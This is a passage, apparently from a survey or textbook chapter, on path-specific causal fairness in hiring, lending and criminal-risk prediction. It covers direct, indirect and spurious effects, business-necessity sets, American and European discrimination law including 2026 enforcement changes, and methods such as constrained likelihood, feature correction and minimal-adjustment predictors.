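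No intervention on the arrows that leave A can reach the spurious part. Let 𝔞 be any assignment of values to all of those arrows, the same for everyone. Among people from the same neighbourhood, the response Y(𝔞) is independent of A, so the gap that remains is

E[Y(𝔞) | A = 1] − E[Y(𝔞) | A = 0] = Σ_z E[Y(𝔞) | Z = z] {P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0)},

where Z is whether a person lives nearby. The intervention appears only in the first factor. The second factor records who lives where, and no arrow from A leads to Z. If every arrow carries 0, the two groups have hiring rates of 0.45 and 0.41, and if every arrow carries 1, they have rates of 0.25 and 0.21. The gap is 4 points in both cases. If the employer gave the bonus only to people without a conviction, setting the arrows to 1 would close the gap, but only by taking the bonus away from everyone. The two groups would still live in different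 places.

To remove the spurious part, an analyst has to intervene on the neighbourhood, for example by setting the arrow Z→Y to the same value for everyone. Mhasawade and Chunara (2021), in *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, extend this approach. They treat a neighbourhood's socioeconomic status as a protected attribute, alongside an individual attribute such as perceived race, and change both along forbidden routes. Their method requires that no individual feature affect the neighbourhood attribute. Income, for example, violates this requirement because a person's income contributes to the neighbourhood's average income, which in turn affects the person, creating a cycle.

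Whether the spurious part of a disparity is objectionable depends on where it comes from. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a firm that hires accountants based on a test. Women do better than men of the same age, but older applicants also do better, and the women who apply are younger than the men. Women's indirect advantage of 14 points cancels their spurious disadvantage of 14 points, so the firm hires the same share of each sex. This may be acceptable if the women are younger because many of them later choose another profession, but probably not if bad treatment drives older women out.

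### The standard fairness model

An analyst needs a graph to calculate the three parts, but not a complete one. The standard fairness model of Plečko and Bareinboim sorts all the variables into four groups: the protected attribute A, the outcome Y, the confounders Z, which A does not affect, and the mediators W, which it may affect. Attribute and confounders may share hidden causes, but the model assumes no other hidden confounding between the groups. Nobody has to draw the arrows inside a group. The responses in the three steps then follow from one formula:

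E[Y(a, W(a′)) | A = a″] = Σ_{z, w} E[Y | a, z, w] P(w | a′, z) P(z | a″).

The direct part changes a, the indirect part changes a′ and the spurious part changes a″. Because the mediators form a single block, the model contains only one indirect route, and a recanting witness cannot arise. But an analyst then cannot permit one mediator and forbid another. At the construction agency, the analyst would have to permit both strength and the number of children or forbid both.

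Sorting variables into confounders and mediators takes less work than drawing every arrow, but the result can depend on how they are sorted. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) analyse the difference between men's and women's incomes in American census data. In their first model, education is the confounder and working hours are the mediator. The gap in the share of people on low incomes is about 19 percentage points, and the direct effect of sex accounts for about 16 of them. In their second model, the confounders are country of origin and the variable "relationship", and the mediators are working hours and occupation. The gap is then 17.4 points, of which 16.8 are spurious, and they conclude that sex has no substantial effect.

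That conclusion depends on the assumption that sex does not affect the relationship variable, which is very hard to defend because its categories include "husband" and "wife". Nabi and Shpitser, using an earlier version of the same data, treat the closely related marital status as a mediator and forbid the routes through it. If relationship were also a mediator, most of the 16.8 points would count as an effect of sex.

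### Business-necessity sets

In American law, an employer may sometimes use a characteristic associated with race or sex because the business needs it. Plečko and Bareinboim represent this exception with a business-necessity set. In the standard fairness model, the set can be empty or contain the confounders, the mediators or both. Any part of the gap that the set does not cover must be zero, and the set never covers the direct part. If the set contains only the mediators, for example, the direct and spurious parts must be zero, but the indirect part may be any size.

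The 2023 paper also allows the direct route into the set, so a list with a zero or a one for each route describes the whole choice. It also restricts the permitted routes, which path-specific criteria usually don't. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that an effect along a permitted route should be as large for a prediction as for the outcome being predicted.

Suppose that, for both sexes, 80% of people with a licence and 50% of people without one do the job well. Since 60% of men and 40% of women have a licence, the licence route makes women 6 percentage points less likely to do the job well. A model that scores applicants 0.8 or 0.5 according to their licence reproduces this difference. A model that scores them 0.9 or 0.3 doubles it to 12 points. Both models satisfy the usual criteria if the licence route is permitted, but the second fails the stricter version.

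An empty set of allowed routes leads to demographic parity, because all three parts of the gap must be zero. A set that contains every route leads to predictive parity, which requires that people with the same prediction have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. No predictor can satisfy both unless the outcome is unrelated to the protected attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim present the two as ends of a range, with a different fairness criterion for each set in between, so a criterion can be chosen by deciding whether to allow each route.

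Turning a score into a decision can enlarge a permitted effect. If the firm hires everyone with a score above 0.6, it hires all licence holders and nobody else, and the difference of 6 points becomes 20. *Mind the Gap* (2024) addresses this by distinguishing weak from strong necessity. Under weak necessity, the firm may pass on the 6 points in the score but not the 14 that the cut-off adds, while strong necessity permits all 20.

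An attribute such as age has too many pairs of values to compare one by one. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) uses slopes instead. The product of the slopes of the arrows along a forbidden route must be zero. Along a permitted route, each slope in the prediction model must equal the corresponding slope in the real process.

### Choosing among the mediators

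The standard fairness model groups confounders together and mediators together, which is too coarse for many disputes. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a lawsuit over software that predicts reoffending for courts in Broward County, Florida. The judge rules that the software may use age, the number of prior offences and the degree of the charge, but not sex or the number of juvenile offences. Age and sex are confounders and the other three variables are mediators, so the judge has allowed only some of the variables in each group. According to *Fair Enough?*, the 2024 version of their framework treats the variables in each group separately and allows any of them to be a business necessity.

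Permitting individual variables can reintroduce the recanting witness problem. Suppose the tribunal in the construction agency case permits the strength test, W, and accepts any route through it. It then accepts A→M→W→Y but still forbids A→M→Y. Both routes start with the arrow A→M, so M, the number of children, would need two values at once.

Backward closure prevents this. A set of permitted mediators is backward closed if it contains every mediator that affects one of its members. If a route passes through a member of such a set, the first mediator on the route either is that member or affects it, so the first mediator is in the set too. The first arrow of a route therefore determines whether the route is permitted, so an edge intervention is enough and there is no recanting witness.

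The strength test on its own is not backward closed, because the number of children affects it. The tribunal could close the set by adding the number of children, but it would then also have to permit the agency's penalty for children. Many tribunals would be unwilling to permit that penalty just to make the effect computable.

Another option is to forbid every route that passes through at least one forbidden variable. The forbidden set then has to be backward closed instead. No other mediator affects the number of children, so a forbidden set containing only that variable qualifies. This forbids A→M→Y and A→M→W→Y but permits A→W→Y, which gives the response derived earlier, Y(a, M(a), W(a′, M(a))).

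The judge's ruling in the Florida example is incomplete because it covers individual variables but not routes that contain both forbidden and permitted ones. If juvenile offences affect the number of later offences, one route from race to the prediction passes through the number of juvenile offences, a forbidden variable, and then the number of later offences, a permitted one. If the judge permits this route, the number of juvenile offences is a recanting witness. If the judge forbids it, the data can determine the effect, given the model's other assumptions.

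Berarducci and colleagues use a calculation that accounts for this structure. They put the mediators in causal order and switch the arrow from A into each one in turn, letting later mediators respond to changes in earlier ones. For the woman with two children, switching A→M takes 14 points off her rating and switching A→W takes off another 12. The figure for each mediator covers the routes that reach that mediator first. Reporting 12 points as the effect of strength would therefore leave out the 8 points she lost on the test because of her children.

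### Verdicts on the hiring example

The table compares the criteria for two employers, first with only A→Y forbidden and then with the licence route also forbidden. It assumes no confounding, equal numbers of men and women, and men as the baseline for criteria that need one. The original employer fails every criterion in both cases.

| Criterion | Hires everyone with a licence: route permitted | Hires everyone with a licence: route forbidden | Opposite preferences: route permitted | Opposite preferences: route forbidden |
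|---|---|---|---|---|
| No average direct effect | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Average effect of forbidden routes between −0.05 and 0.05 | Passes (0) | Fails (−0.20) | Passes (0) | Passes (0.04) |
| Same decision for each individual | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Same average, with each person's actual group as the baseline | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Business-necessity set, permitted effects unrestricted | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
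| Business-necessity set, permitted effects equal to those on job performance | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The first row never changes because a criterion that covers only A→Y cannot prohibit the use of the licence. In the last row, the firm that hires on the licence fails even when the licence is permitted, because it turns a 6-point difference in job performance into a 20-point difference in hiring. The firm would pass under strong necessity.

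## Deciding which routes count as discrimination

The firm that hires everyone with a licence passes five of the six criteria in the last table if we permit the licence route, but only one if we forbid it. We can't determine from the graph or the data whether to permit the route, so we have to justify that choice on other grounds.

### Intuition, expertise and law

Nabi and Shpitser treat human intuition as the "gold standard" and reject an approach to fairness if it gives counter-intuitive verdicts in examples. They call the choice of forbidden paths a "domain specific issue". A path from sex through a fitness test to a hiring decision may be fair for construction work but not for accounting, even though the two graphs look the same. In their construction agency example, they forbid the penalty for having children because of a consensus that women's careers should not suffer for the biological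 necessity of bearing children.

Intuition can settle which paths count as discrimination as long as people share it. When Nabi and Shpitser predict reoffending in Florida, they permit the path from race through prior convictions, which they say they assume for illustration. Someone who believes that police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct would forbid at least part of that path.

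Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) measured such disagreement in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*. Two experts independently decided which arrows should enter a lending decision and which of them were acceptable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.81 on which arrows to include and 0.74 on which were acceptable. With only two experts, the difference may mean little. Kareem and Çeliktaş want lenders to publish their labelled graphs before using a model, so that no lender can relabel a path after someone complains. This would not ensure that the original labels were right.

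Plečko and Bareinboim base their framework on legal doctrine instead, and look to policymakers, social scientists and lawyers to interpret it. Courts and legislatures have an authority that a researcher's intuition lacks. But their doctrines differ between countries and can change quickly, and a lawful decision may still be unfair.

### The dispute over Berkeley

In the version of Plečko and Bareinboim's Berkeley model with no direct advantage for men, the whole 14-point gap arises because men apply more often to science departments, which admit a larger share of their applicants. All 14 points count as discrimination if we forbid the path through choice of department, and none do if we permit it.

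Chiappa and Gillam say that the effect of gender through department choice "is not unfair". The argument for this view is that applicants choose their departments, and each department treats the men and women who apply to it alike. A woman rejected by a crowded department would also have been rejected if she had been a man applying there. Equalising the overall admission rates without changing who applies where would require some departments to prefer women to equally qualified men.

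The opposing argument is that women's choice of department was not free. Plečko and Bareinboim write that using department choice "might be deemed acceptable", but they attribute women's lower rate of applying to science to "various societal pressures". In their equations, a fifth of women would have applied to a science department if they had been men. Peter Bickel and his colleagues, who published the original analysis of the real applicants in 1975, thought that the admissions committees were fair on the whole, but that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

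The two sides can agree on every number in the model but disagree about how free the choices were and whether a university should answer for pressures it did not create. Evidence about whether school counsellors had discouraged able girls from studying mathematics, for example, could help with the first question. The second is about responsibility, and its answer may depend on what the university controls. Berkeley could not change its applicants' upbringing, but a university can decide how many places each department has. Even someone who accepts the applicants' choices might therefore object to how the university distributes places.

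### Translating legal doctrines into routes

American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group. Business necessity is a defence to a claim of disparate impact. Redlining originally meant refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods because of who lived there, and researchers now also use the word for other proxies.

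| Legal concept | Usual translation |
|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Effect along A→Y |
| Disparate impact | Effect through mediators, or any large gap between groups |
| Business necessity | Permitted mediator |
| Redlining | Forbidden mediator that stands in for the protected attribute |

Papers differ in how they translate legal concepts into causal terms. Plečko and Bareinboim's 2023 paper links disparate impact to indirect effects, while *Mind the Gap* also includes direct effects and spurious gaps. *PopResume* (2026), which audits AI systems that screen résumés, treats legal liability as depending on whether a disparity comes through business necessity or redlining.

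The translation works well for *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact. The company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. In graph terms, the path from race through schooling to hiring was forbidden because the schooling was not necessary for the job.

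Intent is harder to represent in a causal graph. *The Fairness Field Guide* notes that disparate treatment depends on discriminatory intent, whereas machine-learning researchers often consider a system free of it if the system doesn't use the protected attribute. Suppose that one firm requires a licence for safety and another requires it to keep women out. Their graphs and hiring data could be identical, with no arrow A→Y, but the second firm has intentionally discriminated. The graph shows only what happens once the rule is in place, not why the firm chose it. Conversely, a language model may respond to women's names even though nobody intended it to.

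Disparate-impact law also differs in the cause it examines, because a path criterion concerns the effect of race or sex on a decision, whereas a plaintiff under Title VII must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that workers at a salmon business had to identify the practices responsible, and could not rely only on the contrast between its mostly nonwhite cannery workers and its mostly white workforce in other jobs.

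We can measure the effect of a practice by removing it and recalculating the gap. Take the earlier employer who gives a 10-point bonus to people who live near the site, but let A be race, and suppose that race and neighbourhood are associated only through common historical causes. With the bonus, the employer hires 45% of one group and 21% of the other. Without it, the rates would be 38% and 18%. The bonus therefore adds 4 points to the gap, and a plaintiff could challenge it. A path criterion would not count those 4 points because no path leads from race to neighbourhood in this graph.

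Business necessity doesn't always end a case either. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

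Suppose a firm has equal numbers of male and female applicants and hires everyone with a licence, which means 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and 80% of those hired do the job well. A practical test would select 52% of the men and 48% of the women, and 80% of those selected would do the job well. The firm would hire just as many people, but the gap in hiring rates would shrink from 20 percentage points to 4. If the licence is a permitted mediator with no limit on its effect, the firm passes the path criterion whether or not it knows about the test. Under the third step, however, it could lose if it refused to use the test.

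A limit on the total effect of the forbidden routes can also be more lenient than the law, because effects along different routes may cancel out. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a written test excluded a larger share of Black than of white candidates for promotion, but the state promoted a larger share of Black candidates overall. The Supreme Court held that the favourable final result was not a defence.

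### American enforcement in 2026

Since April 2025, the US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. Executive Order 14281, signed that month, seeks to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (McGuireWoods, 2025). According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the order directs agencies to give such enforcement low priority. It also directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that use the standard.

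In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey (2025). The Justice Department removed the disparate impact standard from its rules for federally funded programmes that December. Ogletree lists the Interior, Transportation and Agriculture departments among those that followed, and the Labor Department did the same in July 2026. In January 2026, the housing department proposed rescinding its own disparate impact rules and leaving the question to the courts, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). In April, the consumer finance bureau dropped the standard for lending in a final rule due to take effect about three months later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final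 Rule* (2026).

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued its opinion on 9 June 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. Under the opinion, unequal effects matter only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated intentionally. An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are related to the job.

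This changes whether a route counts as discriminatory by default. Under the EEOC's 1978 guidelines, a test with an adverse impact counted as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it. That rule resembles the sceptic's viewpoint of Kilbertus and colleagues. The Office of Legal Counsel's reading is closer to their benevolent viewpoint, because it permits a mediator unless the plaintiff can show that the mediator has no plausible connection to the job.

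Criminal records are an example. In 2012, the EEOC issued guidance warning employers that excluding people with records could have an unlawful disparate impact. It voted to rescind that guidance on 28 October 2026, with immediate effect. Federal policy is now much more lenient about the path from race through a criminal record to a hiring decision, although Congress has not changed the statute. The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines. The National Law Review reports that final action is scheduled for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

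Disparate impact remains part of Title VII, and workers can still sue under it or under state laws (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026). Courts will decide whether the new reading is right. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the standard is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for AI hiring tools. Burrows thinks the test for any screening device should be whether it measures what the job requires.

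The Office of Legal Counsel objects mainly that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others. The Office adds that even a race-neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer who replaced a licence requirement with a practical test to narrow a racial gap could be breaking the law, even if the test was just as good at selecting workers.

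### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under Directive 2006/54/EC, indirect sex discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires such a practice to be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". A less discriminatory alternative can therefore undermine the employer's justification, whereas American law considers alternatives in a separate step.

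Direct discrimination in Britain does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James had to pay at 61, but his wife, also 61, did not. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination. A causal graph of this case would put pension status between sex and the price, so the effect of sex on the price would be indirect. The court treated the discrimination as direct because the pension age itself depended on sex.

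A claimant may not need a causal graph. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants had lower pass rates on a test required for promotion, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they could bring a claim of indirect discrimination without explaining the difference, though the employer could still try to justify the test.

### Injustice before the decision

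One objection to path criteria is that allowing a mediator can excuse the injustice that produced it. Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated 10,000 loan applicants. In one version, being a woman lowers an applicant's credit score by 50 points but has no direct effect on the decision. The model approves 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women. The researchers label the path through credit scores as acceptable, so their measure of harm is zero. The simulation includes no cause for the lower scores. If the cause were that lenders had previously turned women away, a lender could pass this audit while perpetuating the effects of that discrimination.

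One reply is that the label applies only to the lender's current decision. An analyst can make the credit score the outcome of a second audit and ask which paths from sex to the score are fair. Permitting a licence requirement in a hiring audit does not excuse a training school that rejects women. Separate audits can show who is responsible, but they do not help a woman who has already lost the job. If the same institution made both decisions, one audit should cover both. For example, if a bank's own past refusals lowered women's scores, the audit should start with those refusals.

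In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court noted that Black residents had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. It did not hold Duke Power responsible for the schools, but it would not let the company use the resulting differences unless they mattered to the job. *Griggs* thus suggests that an earlier injustice can be a reason to require stronger justification for a mediator without forbidding it. This seems better for hiring than choosing between two labels, because some jobs require skills that people have had unequal chances to acquire. The weak form of business necessity in *Mind the Gap* is close to this idea, since it lets a firm pass on a difference in job performance but not enlarge it.

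### Splitting a variable in two

A second objection is that one variable can mix permitted and forbidden content. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) warns that algorithms designed to reduce disparities may penalise women who have short hair or programming skills, because both are associated with men. Programming skills may be essential to a job even though they also reveal something about an applicant's sex. *PopResume* divides mediators into business-necessity and redlining components, but a single résumé entry, such as the name of a college, can belong to both.

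Whether the construction agency's strength test leads to a fair decision can depend on how an analyst draws the graph. Suppose the agency now ignores sex and children and hires anyone who scores at least 70 on the test. A woman without children scores 68, but she would have scored 80 as a man. The analyst first draws the test as a single node, W, and permits it, so the rejection counts as fair.

Now suppose the score is the sum of two parts. L measures how well applicants lift the loads they would handle on site, and P measures pull-ups, which are not part of the job. Being a woman lowers this applicant's score by 5 points on L and 7 on P. The analyst replaces A→W→Y with two paths, A→L→Y and A→P→Y, and permits only the first. Setting A→L to 1 and A→P to 0 gives a score of 75, so the rejection is unfair.

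| Graph and labels | Points lost through forbidden paths | Score without that loss | Fair to reject her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node, permitted | 0 | 68 | Yes |
| One node, forbidden | 12 | 80 | No |
| Two nodes, only lifting permitted | 7 | 75 | No |

The woman, the test and the agency's rule are the same in every row. No edge intervention on sex in the first graph can produce the score of 75, because it can give A→W only one value.

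The finer graph allows better labels but can make the effect impossible to compute from the data. If an unrecorded variable such as general fitness affects both lifting (L) and pull-ups (P), then L and P belong to the same district. Giving sex (A) different values along A→L and A→P makes that district recanting, so the data do not determine the average hiring rate under that intervention. The analyst would have to record fitness or make a stronger assumption, such as that sex changes each part of the score by the same amount for everyone. The coarser graph avoids the problem by treating the two parts as one.

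The splitting could also go on indefinitely, because lifting depends partly on technique, which people may learn in earlier construction jobs that were harder for women to get. A practical stopping point is parts the employer could use separately. The agency can drop the pull-ups, but it probably can't measure lifting without technique. Under a similar rule in Title VII, a plaintiff must normally identify a particular practice but may challenge the whole decision process if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. An employer that draws its own graph has a reason to stop earlier, since a single node called "strength" is easier to defend than a separate node for pull-ups.

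## Building predictors and decision rules that meet a path criterion

If a firm trains a model on its past hiring decisions, the model will usually reproduce them, including any effects sex had along forbidden paths. To prevent this, a developer can constrain the model, correct the features it receives or restrict the decisions based on it. Each approach makes the model worse at reproducing past decisions, which is partly intended because those decisions were unfair.

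### The closest distribution without the forbidden effect

Nabi and Shpitser look for the distribution that is closest to that of the observed data while keeping the forbidden effect within chosen limits. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and describe the result as a hypothetical "fair world".

They find this distribution by constrained maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the model parameters α that make the observed data D most probable. The constrained version solves

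maximise L(D; α) subject to ε_l ≤ g(D) ≤ ε_u,

where g(D) is an estimate of the forbidden effect. If only A→Y is forbidden and the outcome follows a linear equation without interactions, the effect is the coefficient on A, and setting both limits to zero amounts to leaving A out. A route through a mediator involves coefficients from several equations at once, so the constraint is harder to satisfy.

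After fitting the model, the method must also deal with new applicants, whose data come from the actual world. When a woman applies to the construction agency, her number of children already reflects the influence of her sex. If the agency entered that number into a model of the fair world, the forbidden effect could return. Nabi and Shpitser criticise the earlier method of Zhang, Wu and Wu for repairing the training data but not the new cases.

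Their own solution is to predict from only the features whose distribution the constraint does not change, and to average over the rest. In the hiring example, the usual estimate of the direct effect relies on a model of hiring and a model of licences, and the constraint may change both, so the prediction depends only on sex and background characteristics. Two women with the same background get the same score even if only one has a licence, although the path through licences is permitted.

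Nabi and Shpitser accept this loss. They argue that any fair method must ignore some of the information it has about a person, because making the best use of all of it produces the discrimination. A developer can keep more features by constraining fewer parts of the model, but the fair world is then generally further from the data.

The same method can also increase an effect. For affirmative action, Nabi and Shpitser suggest setting a lower limit on the effect along chosen paths, such as the path through academic merit.

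### Results on reoffending and income

Nabi and Shpitser tested the method on two datasets. The first came from COMPAS, risk-assessment software that American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained the scores of more than 11,000 people in Broward County, Florida, along with records of who reoffended within two years. Nabi and Shpitser predicted reoffending from race, prior convictions, age and gender, and forbade only the direct effect of race.

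The second, the Adult dataset, contains records of 48,842 people, including whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They forbade the direct effect of sex and every route through marital status, and permitted the other routes through education and work. In both cases they required the forbidden effect, measured as an odds ratio, to lie between 0.95 and 1.05.

| Data | Forbidden effect before the constraint | Accuracy without a constraint | Accuracy with the constraint | Accuracy with the attribute left out |
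|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.3 | 67.8% | 66.4% | 64.0% |
| Adult | 3.16 | 82% | 72% | 82% |

An effect of 3.16 means that a woman's odds of a high income would have been about three times as high if her sex and marital status had been what they would be for a man.

On the COMPAS data, the constraint lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and leaving out race lowered it by 3.8. On the Adult data, the constrained model was only 72% accurate. It predicted income from sex, age and nationality alone, after averaging over marital status, education, occupation, type of employer and working hours. Chiappa and Gillam, who later used the same data, describe 74% as the accuracy of a dummy classifier, so the constrained model had lost nearly all its practical value.

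Nabi and Shpitser also used the COMPAS data to examine the software itself. They had neither its formula nor all its inputs, so they built an approximation that used prior convictions, age and gender to predict whether a defendant's score was high. They left out race because the software does not use it. In a model consistent with this approximation, the direct effect of race was 2.1, meaning that a white defendant's odds of being predicted to reoffend would have been 2.1 times as high had he been Black. They called this their best guess and concluded that the software was severely discriminatory.

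The 2.1 probably reflects inputs that the graph omits, rather than a response to race itself. COMPAS also considers family history and social status. If race affects those inputs, their influence on the score is counted in the estimated direct effect. Someone who accepts family history as a legitimate factor would therefore judge the 2.1 differently.

### Why leaving out the attribute is not enough

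Removing an input from a model removes only the arrow from that input to the prediction. In the Adult data, leaving out sex did not reduce accuracy, but marital status stayed in the model, so the forbidden path from sex through marital status to the prediction remained.

The remaining inputs can also take over some of the work of the missing one. Suppose that a firm trains a model on the decisions of the original employer, who hired 50% of men and 30% of women with a licence, and 20% of men and 10% of women without one. Half of the applicants are women. If the firm leaves out sex, the model predicts the average hiring rate for each licence status:

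- With a licence: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, because 60% of licence holders are men.
- Without a licence: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14, because 60% of the others are women.

The licence is now worth 28 points, whereas before it was worth 30 to a man and 20 to a woman, or 25 on average. The extra 3 points come from the old preference for men, which the model has attached to the licence because more men have one. The average score is 0.308 for men and 0.252 for women. Part of this gap is a remnant of the direct preference, and is impermissible even if the licence route is permitted. If that route is forbidden, the whole gap is impermissible.

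### When the model of the outcome is wrong

A developer who wants accurate predictions will try many models of the outcome and keep the one that performs best. Nabi and Shpitser warn that this can defeat a constraint on a path-specific effect, because most estimates of the effect rely on that same model. If the model is wrong, the estimate can be wrong too, and the developer may keep the estimate within the limits while the true effect is outside them.

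They demonstrated this with 4,000 simulated records in which the true direct effect was about 3. An outcome model with the wrong interaction terms gave an estimate of 2.7. They then constrained the model until its own estimate lay between −0.5 and 0.5, which would have looked like success. But a more robust estimator put the constrained model's effect at 3.07, so the constraint had not reduced it.

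One safeguard is an estimator that needs no model of the outcome. In the hiring example, an analyst can give more weight to women whose licence status is more common among men. Women with a licence count 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times each, and women without one count 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 times. The weighted hiring rate among women is then

0.4 × 1.5 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.22,

which is the response Y(1, M(0)) found earlier. The calculation uses the observed hiring decisions and the licence rates, but no equation that predicts hiring. It does require a correct model of how sex and background affect licences. Another safeguard is the estimator described earlier that combines three models and needs only two of them to be right.

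With either estimator, the developer can choose the outcome model purely for accuracy. However, predictions can use only background characteristics, because the constraint now applies to the models of sex and licences.

### Correcting the affected features

Chiappa and Gillam object to averaging away everything an applicant has achieved. Their method keeps her features but corrects those that the forbidden paths have altered. It uses the three steps of path-specific counterfactual fairness and outputs a complete, corrected record.

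In the construction agency example, if only the route from sex through strength is permitted, the correction changes the woman's number of children from two to none and her test score from 60 to 68. The agency then gives her the rating of 68 found earlier and hires her. Under Nabi and Shpitser's rule, the agency would instead ignore her test score and judge her by an average for women with her background.

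How well the correction works depends on how accurate the model's equations are. Chiappa and Gillam consider a case where the true equation for a feature contains a non-linear term in sex that the model omits. The estimated noise then includes this term, even though the noise is supposed to represent the part of a person that sex does not affect. The method carries this noise over unchanged, so some of the forbidden influence remains after the correction.

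Their remedy is to replace the noise with a hidden variable that a neural network infers for each corrected feature, and to add a penalty during training if the variable's distribution differs between men and women. They tested the method on three datasets:

- *Berkeley admissions.* They altered the records of 4,526 applicants to add a preference for men. A model that used this preference as well as department had an accuracy of 71.6%, and one that used only department had 67.9%. The corrected model had 67.1%, close to the target.
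- *Adult.* With the same forbidden routes as Nabi and Shpitser, accuracy was about 80% for much of the training, compared with their 72%.
- *German Credit.* On records of 1,000 loan applicants, accuracy was 76% with and without the correction.

Accuracy on the Adult dataset depends on when training stops. Before Chiappa and Gillam switched on the penalty, corrected accuracy was 81.7%, but the hidden variable for marital status still differed greatly between men and women. Accuracy was 80.2% after 8,000 training steps, 79.4% after 15,000 and 74.0% after 20,000. The comparison with 72% also covers only accuracy, so it does not show that the two models removed the same amount of the forbidden effect.

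Chikahara and colleagues instead add to the training loss a penalty based on their upper bound for the probability that a person's two decisions differ. They report fairer predictions for individuals than either earlier method, with slightly lower accuracy. But because of the bound's weakness described earlier, a heavy penalty pushes the classifier towards giving nearly everyone the same decision.

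### The smallest change that removes an effect

For some criteria, a developer can calculate the most accurate fair predictor directly. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, take the best unconstrained predictor and derive the smallest adjustment, in mean squared terms, that reduces a chosen path-specific effect to zero:

new prediction = old prediction − Θ × D / E[D²].

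Θ is the forbidden effect in the old predictions. D is different for each kind of person and measures how strongly a change in that person's prediction alters the effect. When the direct effect of being a woman is forbidden, D is −1/P(man) for a man. For a woman with licence status m, it is

P(m | man) / [P(woman) × P(m | woman)].

In the hiring example, Θ is −0.16. D is −2 for every man, 3 for a woman with a licence and 1.33 for a woman without one, and the average of D² is 4.33. The table compares the resulting predictor with two simpler ones. All three have an average direct effect of zero, with men as the baseline.

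| Predictor | Man, licence | Man, no licence | Woman, licence | Woman, no licence | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hiring rates | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Treats everyone as a man | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.0110 |
| Leaves out sex | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.0060 |
| Smallest adjustment | 0.426 | 0.126 | 0.411 | 0.149 | 0.0059 |

Women with a licence get the largest adjustment. They are less common than men with a licence, so changing their predictions adds little to the overall error but changes the direct effect a lot. Nabi and Benkeser describe a general pattern in which the adjustments are concentrated on people with unusual combinations of characteristics. The increases and decreases cancel out, so the overall predicted hiring rate remains 28%, whereas treating everyone as a man would raise it to 35%.

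The formula also gives in advance the mean squared change needed for fairness, Θ²/E[D²]. Removing a larger forbidden effect requires a larger change, but less change is needed when a few kinds of people have a strong influence on the effect.

However, the last row of the table is hard to defend to an applicant. A woman with a licence still scores 1.5 points lower than a man with one, and a woman without a licence scores 2.3 points higher than a man without one. The constraint permits these differences because they cancel in the average, but each is due to sex alone. In exchange, the mean squared change falls from 0.0060 to 0.0059. A firm that wants to pass the Carson test would do better to leave out sex. Being able to use race in opposite directions might also partly explain why the constrained COMPAS model was more accurate than the one without race.

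### Continuous attributes

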